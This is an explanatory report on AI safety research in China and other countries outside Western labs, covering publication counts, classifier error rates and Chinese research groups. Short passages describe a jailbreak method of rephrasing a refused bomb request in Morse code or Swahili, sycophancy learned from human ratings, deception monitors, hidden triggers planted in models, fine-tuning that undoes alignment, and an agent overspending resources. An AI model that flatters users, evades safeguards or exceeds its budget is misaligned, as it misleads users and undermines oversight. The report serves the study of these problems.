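# AI Safety Research Outside Western Labs: What Publication and Collaboration Data Show

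## AI safety research, and the records used to measure it

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its best-known centres are in the United States and Britain. They include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as universities and the British government's AI Security Institute. Researchers in China, India, Singapore, Russia and elsewhere work on the same problems, and outsiders know them mainly through what they publish. Papers list their authors, the authors' employers, a date and references, so an analyst with a large enough collection can estimate how much safety work a country produces and who its researchers write with.

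Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still do harm if a criminal uses it, and a system can fail in conditions its developers never tested, so safety researchers also study misuse, reliability and testing.

### What safety researchers do

The standard method of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that ratings are a flawed stand-in for good behaviour. People tend to like praise, so training on their ratings can teach a model to flatter them. In one of the report's examples, a user asks a model for its opinion of a haiku about a giraffe, and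 the model calls the poem lovely without mentioning that it breaks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a model. A model consists largely of numbers set during training, and even its developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. This research has produced monitors that scan a model's internal computation for signs of deception while the model runs. Bengio and colleagues describe them as efficient but not yet reliable.

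Robustness testing looks for ways around a model's safeguards. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot how to build a bomb and, when it refuses, repeat the request in Morse code or in Swahili, a language that makes up little of the training data. If the chatbot then gives instructions, the developer can train the model on similar examples, which is called adversarial training. Many current models resist most of the older tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones.

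A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much damage a model could help somebody do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports one example. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, partly on its skill at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. They judged it well below the strongest recent models. They tested it after its launch on 16 July 2026 and before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

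### Where the field ends

People disagree about what counts as AI safety research beyond clear cases like these. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) publishes counts of AI papers by country. Its staff found no authoritative journal, repository category or accepted standard for AI safety, so they wrote their own definition. It covers research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on bias in credit-scoring systems and on keeping control of very capable AI systems. It excludes philosophical argument about what fairness means, research agendas, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and the use of AI against other dangers, such as crime.

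ETO calls this definition broad by design, and applying it takes a good deal of judgement. ETO's *Documentation* for its underlying database describes a trial in which researchers independently labelled 256 articles a second time. The two sets of labels matched in 75% of cases.

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report from the Beijing group Concordia AI, covers only frontier AI safety, which means safety research on the most capable general-purpose models, including misuse and loss of human control. It reports nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the half-year to spring 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page shows 6,772 English-language articles from institutions in China for 2019 to 2024, or more than 90 a month. The periods and methods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from Concordia AI's much narrower definition of AI safety, so any count of "AI safety papers" should be reported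 with the name of its dataset.

### Why the location of the work matters

Strong models now come from many countries. Of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues list as examples, five are Chinese, three are American, and the other four come from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, from December 2025, says Chinese models seem to have caught up with foreign ones, or even passed them, in capability and adoption. The two assessments need not conflict, because the UK AISI figure covers only cyber tasks.

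GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and alter them. A developer cannot recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model and run it unmonitored. Businesses in many countries already rely on Chinese open models; Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* gives Alibaba's Qwen family as an example. If a company in Beijing or Seoul does a poor job of training its model to refuse requests for malware, the victims may live anywhere. The same is true of a company in California, so Chinese and Indian researchers have reason to follow American safety work.

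### Safety capacity

Safety capacity is a country's ability to do safety research and apply it to its own models. It depends on trained people, the papers they write, institutions that can fund the work and set tests, enough computing power to experiment on large models, and companies that adopt the results.

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) found a growing body of Chinese papers on the alignment and robustness of frontier systems, much of it from groups at top universities and relatively little from the leading AI companies. A country in this position has safety researchers and papers, but its companies may sell models on which nobody has tried the methods in those papers.

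Institutions can also grow in ways that a count of papers would almost entirely miss. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited Chinese companies to enter their models for safety tests in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

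| Part of safety capacity | What one can learn from publications | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| People | Names, employers and co-authors of those who publish | Staff who never publish; the share of a person's time that goes to safety |
| Papers | Number, subject, date and citations | Secret work; whether the method holds up in practice |
| Institutions | Which universities, institutes and companies employ the authors | Budgets, legal powers, influence over developers |
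| Computing power | The models and hardware that authors report using | The total available for safety experiments |
| Adoption by companies | Papers with company authors; tests that companies describe | Whether a company used a method in the model it released |

Secrecy affects every row of the table. ETO warns that military and commercial researchers may not publish their work openly, or may not write it up at all, and that it cannot tell how much research is hidden. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a country does little safety work, especially if the armed forces or private companies employ most of its experts.

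### Preprints, conference papers, company reports and databases

A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server without waiting for peer review. Preprints appear quickly, which suits a field where models change every few months, but anyone can post a weak one. In AI, conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences. Reviewers choose among the submissions, so accepted papers are a smaller and more selective sample than preprints, and the list is published months later.

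Companies also publish reports on their own models, often called model cards or system cards. These typically describe the model's purpose, training, test scores and safeguards. They come closest to evidence of adoption because they cover models that people use. But the company decides what to include, and Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about safeguards. A report published only on a company's website may also be missing from the databases analysts use for their counts.

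Citation databases gather scattered records and link each paper to the papers it cites. *How it's built* explains that OpenAlex, an open database, continuously collects records from registration agencies such as Crossref and DataCite and from research repositories. ETO's Merged Academic Corpus combines five sources, including OpenAlex, and holds more than 280 million articles. Software compares titles, abstracts, references and other details to remove duplicates, so a preprint and its later conference version should count as one paper.

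The merged records have large gaps. In ETO's corpus, which covers all scholarship and not just AI, 21% of articles have no author data and 28% of the distinct organisations have no country listed. Recent years are always incomplete. Many articles in China-based journals are missing, and ETO looked for safety papers only among articles in English. Filling such gaps can raise a country's total even if nobody there has written anything new. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports the recovery of 23.9 million missing affiliation entries, which reconnected about 20 million works to institutions.

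### Affiliation countries and joint papers

Databases assign papers to countries by the institutions their authors list. This affiliation country may differ from an author's nationality and can change from one paper to the next. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, who was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities before becoming a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. His papers from those American universities count towards the United States, and those he wrote at Tsinghua count towards China. Papers by a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford also count towards the United States.

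A joint paper is one whose authors list institutions in at least two countries. ETO's *Documentation* for its cross-border figures, which include a separate series for AI safety, gives worked examples. A paper with authors from New York University and Oxford counts once, for the United States–United Kingdom pair. Adding an author from Peking University raises the count to three, one for each pair of countries. Adding one from Harvard instead leaves the count at one, because Harvard and New York University are both in the United States.

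Two features of this method matter for small or politically distant pairs of countries. First, ETO leaves out any year in which a pair has fewer than 25 joint papers, because errors in the data could outweigh so small a number. A blank can therefore mean anything from 0 to 24 papers. Second, some authors list more than one employer, and the rule appears to count a paper written by a single researcher with posts in Singapore and China as a joint paper.

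### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". In discussions of AI it covers the control of dangerous systems, ordinary cybersecurity and the policing of political content. According to a note to CSET's translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the standard's Chinese drafters chose "security" for its English title, but CSET wrote "safety" in most places. Sheehan uses "safety/security" where the context does not make the meaning clear.

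CSET also translated a Chinese standard that lists more than 30 specific safety risks. Some, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, would be familiar to regulators anywhere. Others concern answers to questions about China's political system and history. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found a similar mixture in a framework that China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. The framework covers control of online content as well as the abuse of open models and the loss of human control over AI. The China Media Project argues in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that official standards pass off information control as safety.

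Searching Chinese titles for *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", inflates the count of AI safety papers by including work on network security and content moderation. Searching only in English lowers the count because it misses much of what Chinese researchers publish at home. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Isolation of people and isolation of ideas

Analysts use these records to study how isolated safety researchers in rival countries are from one another, and how safety techniques still pass between rivals. Isolation can mean that researchers do no joint work (isolation of people) or that they neither read nor reuse each other's results (isolation of ideas).

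Joint papers show only some of the contact between researchers, who also meet at conferences, change jobs and write to each other. Tracing the spread of ideas requires looking at citations, methods that reappear in a rival's papers or model reports, and who downloads and modifies whose models. These measures can differ sharply from co-authorship counts, because researchers can read foreign work without collaborating with anyone abroad. Sheehan found that Chinese papers on frontier safety often built on work from Western universities, and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes Chinese scholars and policymakers as well informed about AI developments abroad. Ideas may also flow more from the West to China than the other way, because far more Chinese scientists read English than Western scientists read Chinese.

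Some transfers involve no publication. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, reasoning that a state can want even its adversary to have certain safety devices. When Sheehan cited that precedent in August 2024, AI safety had no comparable technology to share. Citations also only partly reflect how ideas spread, because authors cite papers they have barely read, and a company can copy a training method from a published paper without telling anyone.

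## How many safety papers each country publishes

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has the fullest country-by-country count of AI safety papers. It counted 11,829 English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American institution and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one. Germany, Britain and India follow with 2,300 to 2,600 each.

Software picked these papers out of ETO's merged collection of articles in several stages, and its mistakes at each stage affect some countries more than others.

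### How ETO arrives at a national total

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes the table on its *Research Almanac* website. ETO last updated the site on 11 August 2026, but the figures go only up to 2024, and ETO warns that those for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. The software first merges duplicate records and keeps the earliest date, so a preprint from December 2022 that reappears at a conference the following July counts once, for 2022.

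ETO next identifies the papers about AI. Authors who post on the preprint server arXiv choose subject tags for their papers, and the site's editors correct the tags. ETO trained a model on the titles and abstracts of these tagged papers, then ran it on all other articles since 2010 with an English title or abstract. Only articles that the model classifies as being about AI can count as AI safety articles.

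A second program, the safety classifier, then identifies which of the AI papers are about safety. To build it, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. They also wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on particular words, phrases or dates. They applied the rules to the marked articles and 15,000 unmarked ones, and trained the classifier on the resulting labels.

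The classifier imitates how people apply ETO's broad definition, which also covers research on explaining a model's decisions and on robustness to malicious or corrupted inputs. A paper on recognising road signs in blurred photographs and one on stopping a language model from deceiving its users could both qualify. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify, even if they discuss AI safety, and bibliometric studies of safety research do not qualify.

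Judged against the staff's own labels, about 27 of every 100 papers that the classifier tagged as safety research were about something else (73.1% precision), and it missed about 20 of every 100 real safety papers (79.8% recall). These errors largely offset each other in the world total. The Almanac's figures imply about 56,000 safety papers worldwide. At the tested error rates, about 41,000 of those would be genuine and the classifier would have missed another 10,000, for a true total of about 51,000.

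The errors may not offset each other within a country. At a precision of 73.1%, about 15,000 of the 56,000 papers would be false positives, and a country that publishes many other AI papers is likely to have more of them. If false positives fell evenly on the world's other AI papers, they would make up about 3,800 of China's 6,772 safety papers and 1,600 of India's 2,327, but only 2,100 of the 11,829 American ones. The American lead over China would then be more than three to one, instead of less than two to one. ETO's documentation gives error rates only for the whole test set, so the accuracy of this estimate is unknown. The real precision may also be lower than 73.1%. ETO took some of its test articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety papers were probably more common in the test set than in AI research as a whole, and a classifier's precision usually falls when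 the thing it looks for is rarer.

The gaps in Chinese coverage lower China's count. A paper in a Chinese journal can qualify if it has an English abstract, but only if one of ETO's sources includes it. Older versions of ETO's collection covered China-based journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to those journals, which ETO blames on Chinese policies.

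The software assigns each paper to countries by looking up its authors' institutions in a registry of research organisations. A paper with no listed institution counts towards the world total but not towards any country, so missing data lowers national shares. ETO treats any territory with its own international country code as a country. Hong Kong has one, so papers from its universities may not count towards China.

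ETO uses full counting, which credits a paper in full to each country listed on it. An article by two researchers in Texas and one in Tokyo adds one to the American total and one to the Japanese total. Country shares can therefore add up to more than 100%.

### The table for 2019 to 2024

| Country | Safety papers | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per paper | Papers in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
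| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 32.0 | under 100 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 26.9 | under 100 |

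The Emerging Technology Observatory puts the American share of the world total at 21%, the Chinese share at 12% and the Indian share at 4%. These six-year totals don't show how fast China has been catching up. If each country's output had grown at a steady rate, the United States would have gone from about 1,500 papers in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and China from about 460 to 2,100. The real yearly figures will differ, but on this estimate the two countries were close to level by 2024. The same calculation gives India about 65 papers in 2019 and 1,000 in 2024, so its growth rate of 1,481% is high largely because it published so few papers in 2019.

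Average citations favour countries whose papers are older. Most Indian safety papers are recent and have had little time to be cited, which probably explains part of India's low average of 13. The last column of the table avoids this problem because ETO picks out the most-cited tenth separately for each year of publication. India still does poorly on this measure, with only about 4% of its safety papers in the most-cited tenth.

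About 13.5% of China's safety papers are among the most cited, compared with 13.9% for the United States and 12.7% for Britain. Chinese safety papers as a group are therefore being read, although citation counts cannot show whether the readers are in China or abroad. Singapore published fewer than 931 safety papers, too few to appear in the table, but 165 of them, or more than 17%, are among the most cited. Among the countries in the table, only Australia has a higher rate, at 19%.

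Seven of the ten institutions that publish the most safety papers are American universities and companies. Carnegie Mellon University comes first with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Tsinghua leads in the most-cited tenth of safety papers, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's papers in that group average 366 citations, compared with 163 for Tsinghua's. Nanyang Technological University has 75 of these papers, nearly half of Singapore's total.

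Among companies, Microsoft has 326 safety papers, Tencent 162, Alibaba 125 and Baidu 76. ETO counts the parts of an organisation separately, so it may undercount papers from companies whose researchers publish under several division names.

### Which countries lean towards safety

China publishes a great deal of AI research, so a large number of safety papers does not necessarily mean that its researchers are especially interested in safety. The specialisation ratio corrects for this by dividing a country's share of the world's safety papers by its share of all AI papers. A ratio above 1 means that safety papers make up a larger share of the country's AI research than of the world's.

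The first figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) cover 2017 to 2022. *The state of global AI safety research* reports that about 40% of safety papers had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts those shares at 18% and 25% for AI papers of all kinds. The American share of safety papers was therefore about 2.2 times the American share of all AI papers, while the Chinese share was about half as large for safety as for AI overall. Semafor, which had early access to the safety study in April 2024, reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021.

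The current Almanac has the data to do the same calculation for more countries. For 2019 to 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory counts 459,932 Chinese papers on AI of all kinds (25% of the world total), 261,681 American ones (14%) and 186,797 Indian ones (10%). About 3.1% of AI papers worldwide are safety papers. A country's specialisation ratio is the percentage of its AI papers that are safety papers, divided by 3.1.

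| Country | AI papers of all kinds | Safety papers per 100 AI papers | Specialisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Canada | 44,181 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| France | 40,424 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Italy | 42,216 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 57,389 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| China | 459,932 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| India | 186,797 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

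China's ratio is the same as in the first edition. The American ratio has dropped from 2.2 to 1.5. For reasons explained below, the drop may be due more to ETO's data than to any change in American research.

The ratio measures a country's emphasis on safety, not its number of safety papers. Japan and China have the same ratio, but China published seven times as many safety papers. Citations follow the same pattern as paper counts. Chinese institutions have 33% of the most-cited AI papers and American ones 24%, but in safety the United States leads by 30% to 16%. Nine of the ten institutions with the most AI papers are Chinese and the tenth is French, but only two of the ten with the most safety papers are Chinese.

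Some errors in the raw counts cancel out in the ratio of safety papers to all AI papers. For example, papers published only in Chinese are missing from both totals. But ETO's data overstate China's interest in safety if Chinese researchers publish their safety work in English more often than their other AI work, and understate it if they do so less often.

False positives could make the relative gap between the United States and China look smaller than it is. If the classifier mislabeled other AI papers as safety papers at the same rate in every country, these errors would add about 0.8 to every figure in the third column. Without them, and ignoring the safety papers that the classifier missed, the United States would have 3.7 safety papers per 100 AI papers and China 0.6.

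### Has the American share really halved?

ETO has published three sets of safety figures, and the American share is smaller each time: 40% for 2017 to 2022, 30% for 2018 to 2023 and 21% for 2019 to 2024. China's share was 12% in all three. The data behind the figures also changed, so they are not enough to conclude that the American share of safety research fell by half within a few years.

The biggest known change came in October 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) reports in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* that it removed the Web of Science, a commercial citation database, and with it about 7% of the publications in its collection. ETO also introduced its own method for matching authors to institutions, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. Some national counts fell as a result. ETO found that the lost publications were spread fairly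 evenly over regions and fields, so their removal alone should not have lowered the US count much. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the changed collection.

The change log does not mention a new safety classifier or explain the earlier drop from 40% to 30%. Its only entry between those two editions records the addition of new subjects in December 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which presented the second set of figures, called them "fuzzy estimates" and warned that a small shift between American and European shares might mean nothing.

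The paper counts are more informative than the percentages. The second edition included about 45,000 safety papers, so a 30% share meant roughly 13,500 American ones. The third edition includes 11,829 American papers, about 1,700 fewer. The American total should have risen, because the third edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, and American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024. At least part of the decline must therefore come from changes in the data.

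No country clearly gained the share that the United States lost. Between the first and second editions, the American share fell by ten percentage points, the European share fell by one, and the Chinese share did not change. Those eleven points went either to the rest of the world or to papers with no recorded country.

The current figures suggest that some safety papers lack country data. The ten leading countries' shares add up to 95% for the most-cited AI papers but only 74% for the most-cited safety papers, even though full counting pushes such sums up. Researchers in smaller countries are unlikely to have written a quarter of the most influential safety papers when they contribute so little to the rest of AI. Many of the remaining papers probably have no institution in ETO's records, in which case American researchers may have written a good number of them.

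The growth rates are better evidence of a trend because they come from a single edition. American output grew the slowest of the top ten countries, and Chinese output grew more than five times as fast. The American share of safety papers is therefore very probably shrinking, but the fall from 40% to 21% does not measure how quickly.

### Safety papers at the leading AI conferences

Most of the papers that ETO counts were not published at the major AI conferences, which are the most competitive. In 2026, a small grant-funded project looked only at three of these conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, to classify all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019 by title and abstract. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not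 yet announced its papers.

The project defined safety much more narrowly than ETO does. It placed fairness, explainability and truthfulness in separate categories and kept "safety" for subjects such as interpretability, alignment training and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It found 585 safety papers for 2019 to 2024, about 1% of ETO's worldwide count.

The project did not break its results down by country, and its public data alone is not enough to do so. Its software searched the papers' front pages and acknowledgements for a hand-picked list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It confirmed a link for about 600 of the 2,328 papers, leaving roughly three-quarters with no institution attached. Counting all the papers by country would require looking up author affiliations in the papers themselves or in a database such as OpenAlex, which is manageable for a set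 this small.

Stanford's AI Index has published a count of conference papers by country, but it covers "responsible AI", which includes bias and governance as well as alignment and interpretability. According to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), an article in the newsletter China Innovation Watch, selected conferences accepted 788 such papers from the United States and 322 from China in 2024. In 2025, the United States had 394 and China had 812. The United States still has the larger total for 2019 to 2025.

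China's rise fits the growth rates in ETO's table, but the American fall is harder to believe. Nothing obvious happened in 2025 that would have halved American researchers' output of these papers, and the three conferences above accepted over a third more papers that year than in 2024. Responsible AI papers at the leading conferences covered by the AI Index had also increased, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025). A change in how Stanford selected papers or assigned them to countries could produce such a drop. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) warns of "persistent gaps in measurement". Until the cause is clear, the reversal is weak evidence that China has overtaken the United States.

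### What one paper adds to a country's share

Suppose six researchers write a paper about removing racial bias from a credit-scoring system, and four work in the United States, one in China and one in France. Full counting gives each country one paper. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses the same mix of authors to explain fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper so that it adds up to one. The United States gets four-sixths, and China and France get one-sixth each. Some analysts instead divide the credit equally between countries, giving each a third.

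Now suppose that the database holds nine other safety papers, six of them wholly American and three wholly Chinese.

| What the analyst does with the tenth paper | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it in full for each country | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Divides it by author | 67% | 32% | 2% |
| Leaves it out | 67% | 33% | 0% |

An analyst might leave the paper out because of its subject. ETO counts work on bias as safety research, but the conference project would put the paper under ethics and fairness, and Concordia AI, which tracks only frontier safety in China, would have no reason to include it.

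A count can also miss a paper because of where it was published. A count based on ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS leaves out journal papers, even those that fit the definition. ETO also leaves out papers in Chinese journals if they have no English title or abstract.

Full counting credits a country with a whole paper even when its researchers contributed only part of it, which favours countries whose researchers often write with foreigners. It may overstate Singapore's output more than India's, for example, if Singapore's researchers co-author with foreigners more often. The effect on a specialisation ratio is smaller, because full counting raises both of the shares used to calculate it. The effect disappears only if safety papers are as internationally co-authored as other AI papers.

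The choice of database can matter more than the counting rule. Using fractional counting and OpenAlex data, Hung puts China's share of all AI papers at nearly 36% in 2025, a provisional figure. ETO's full count gives 25% for 2019 to 2024, and the AI Index, as CIW reports, gives 17.8% for 2024. Other things being equal, full counting should produce a higher share than fractional counting, but ETO's figure is lower than Hung's, so differences in the years, the sources and the definition of AI must outweigh the effect of the counting rule.

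Anyone can test how much the counting rule matters for safety papers. ETO publishes a free dataset, updated monthly, that shows whether its classifier labeled each paper in OpenAlex as being about AI safety. Combining this with OpenAlex's records of authors and institutions would allow a fractional count for every country, including those outside the Almanac's top ten. The count would still depend on the same classifier and leave out papers that have neither a title nor an abstract in English.

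## What Chinese universities and state-backed institutes study

Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third in ETO's count of safety papers, but ETO defines safety so broadly that the ranking shows little about what they study. A smaller database from Concordia AI, a Beijing group that tracks only frontier safety, sorts Chinese papers by topic and identifies the groups that write them.

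### How Concordia AI selects and sorts papers

Concordia AI's collection starts in April 2023 and includes papers and preprints that study frontier models and to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. Frontier models here are mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. *The State of AI Safety in China* acknowledges that this rule excludes many safety papers that used smaller models. For example, a new way of finding flaws in a small image classifier might also work on a large language model, but a paper that tested it only on the classifier would be excluded.

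The rule about authors also differs from ETO's, which assigns papers to the institution's country. Concordia AI's 2024 list of research groups includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose safety researchers were based in the United States. Some of their papers might count as American under ETO's rule.

Concordia AI sorts the papers into six categories. Five appear below, with examples from the 2024 report. The sixth covers other monitoring work, such as detecting hidden triggers planted in a model.

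| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what a model tends to do, so that its actions benefit society | Getting AI agents to adapt to social norms (Fudan University) |
| Robustness | Whether a model holds up under attack or disturbance | How altered images affect Bard and GPT-4V (Tsinghua and the company RealAI) |
| Systemic safety | Wider dangers, including cyberattacks, deepfakes and scientific misuse | A test for misuse of AI in chemistry (Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China) |
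| Evaluations | Detecting dangerous abilities as they emerge | Tests for power-seeking and self-awareness (Tianjin University) |
| Interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | Decoding beliefs from a language model's internal activity (Peking University) |

Concordia AI identifies the groups behind the papers from the last two or three names on each one. In AI research, the junior author who did most of the work is usually listed first and the supervisor last. A group counts as a "key research group" if at least one member is among those last names on three or more papers. A small laboratory can therefore qualify through one professor, while a department with eight papers split evenly among four professors would not.

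Eleven groups qualified for Concordia AI's list in May 2024. The first list, from October 2023, had thirteen, but its criteria were less strict. Concordia AI dropped five groups that had published too little since, merged two at Tsinghua that worked under the same professor, and added four new ones.

### From 6 papers a month to 57

Concordia AI found an average of 6 papers a month from spring to autumn 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. Its latest annual report came out on 14 July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. That report counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key groups had risen to 28.

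Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, visited China in July 2026 and used the same database. In *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes a rise from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. Concordia AI's average for 2023 suggests that the monthly count started somewhat higher and rose about nine- or tenfold.

Some of that increase probably comes from the rule about frontier models. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and many university groups were still working on smaller systems in early 2023. A group that then moved its experiments to large language models would have entered the database without doing any more safety work. Safety research was also growing worldwide, as its rising share of papers at the leading AI conferences shows, so China's count could rise steeply without China gaining on other countries.

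The Chinese total is hard to compare with the American one. Labenz asked AI chatbots to estimate the monthly output of the English-speaking countries, and their answers ranged from about 50 papers to a few hundred. These guesses vary too widely to be of much use. A real comparison would require applying Concordia AI's rules to American papers.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the 45-degree line

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution, co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's 2026 report. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models. Safety is not the laboratory's stated focus, but its researchers have built several safety tests. SALAD-Bench includes more than 200 questions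 on dangers such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. Another test, FLAMES, covers Chinese values such as harmony as well as the usual standards of harmlessness.

The best-known slogan in Chinese AI safety comes from a speech that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, gave at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Zhou argued that progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, so that the two rise equally. If a model falls below the line, its safety lags behind its capability.

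The principle is hard to apply because neither capability nor safety has a natural unit. Nobody can say how much extra safety corresponds to doubling a model's programming skill, and changing the scale of either axis changes the slope. Concordia AI has tried to quantify the idea with a website that plots capability scores against safety scores for 47 frontier models. Labenz thinks China is currently below the line and found that people there did not much dispute it.

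Zhou also has some influence over official standards. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou chairs a new standards group on AI safety and called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting, on 31 March 2026. Zhou also suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results. The vice-chairs come from bodies that include China's national computer emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the group is likely to deal with both senses of *anquan*.

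*R²AI* (2025), a position paper with Zhou as last author, is the laboratory's fullest statement of how safety could keep up with capability. It divides existing work into two approaches. Developers can train a model first and add safeguards afterwards, but these tend to fail against attacks that nobody planned for. Or they can try to build safety in from the beginning, which is difficult when they cannot foresee every danger. The paper proposes combining a fast model that deals with familiar threats and a slower one that reasons about unfamiliar ones. Both would face simulated attacks in a "safety wind tunnel", and the results would feed back into training. The paper argues for this design but does not show that it works.

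### Tsinghua and its safety hub

Tsinghua has several safety groups. Huang Minlie leads one that works on language models and dialogue, and the university's natural language processing laboratory joined Concordia AI's list in 2024. Researchers at Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research have argued that an aligned AI agent has to respond properly to its surroundings and respect limits on time and money, as well as follow a person's intentions. For example, an agent told to book a cheap flight should not run for six hours and incur a large computing bill to save two dollars.

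In July 2026, a few days before the World AI Conference, Tsinghua's College of AI opened an AI safety hub. Labenz attended the launch and could find no English-language coverage of it. One of the hub's five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua. The speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. These are shared workplaces where safety researchers from different organisations can spend a few months. The Tsinghua hub plans to work in much the same way, hosting researchers from abroad and giving its own students grants to visit other hubs.

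Some of the research presented at the launch built on Western work, and the presenters' slides credited Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Labenz understood that neither the government nor the university funded the hub, and that its money was probably philanthropic. A university event is likely to attract people who admire foreign safety organisations, so the launch is weaker evidence of what the average Chinese AI researcher thinks.

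### Peking University and the fragility of alignment

The best-known safety researcher at Peking University is probably Yang Yaodong, whose work includes methods for using a weaker model to correct a stronger model's answers. His group also wrote *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues), which examines why a little extra training can undo a model's good behaviour. The paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, the leading conference on language processing.

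A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, in a stage called pre-training, and then from a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. The researchers trained open models on different numbers of good examples and then gave them bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster once the bad examples began. The decline slowed when the models had returned to roughly the behaviour learned in pre-training. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data.

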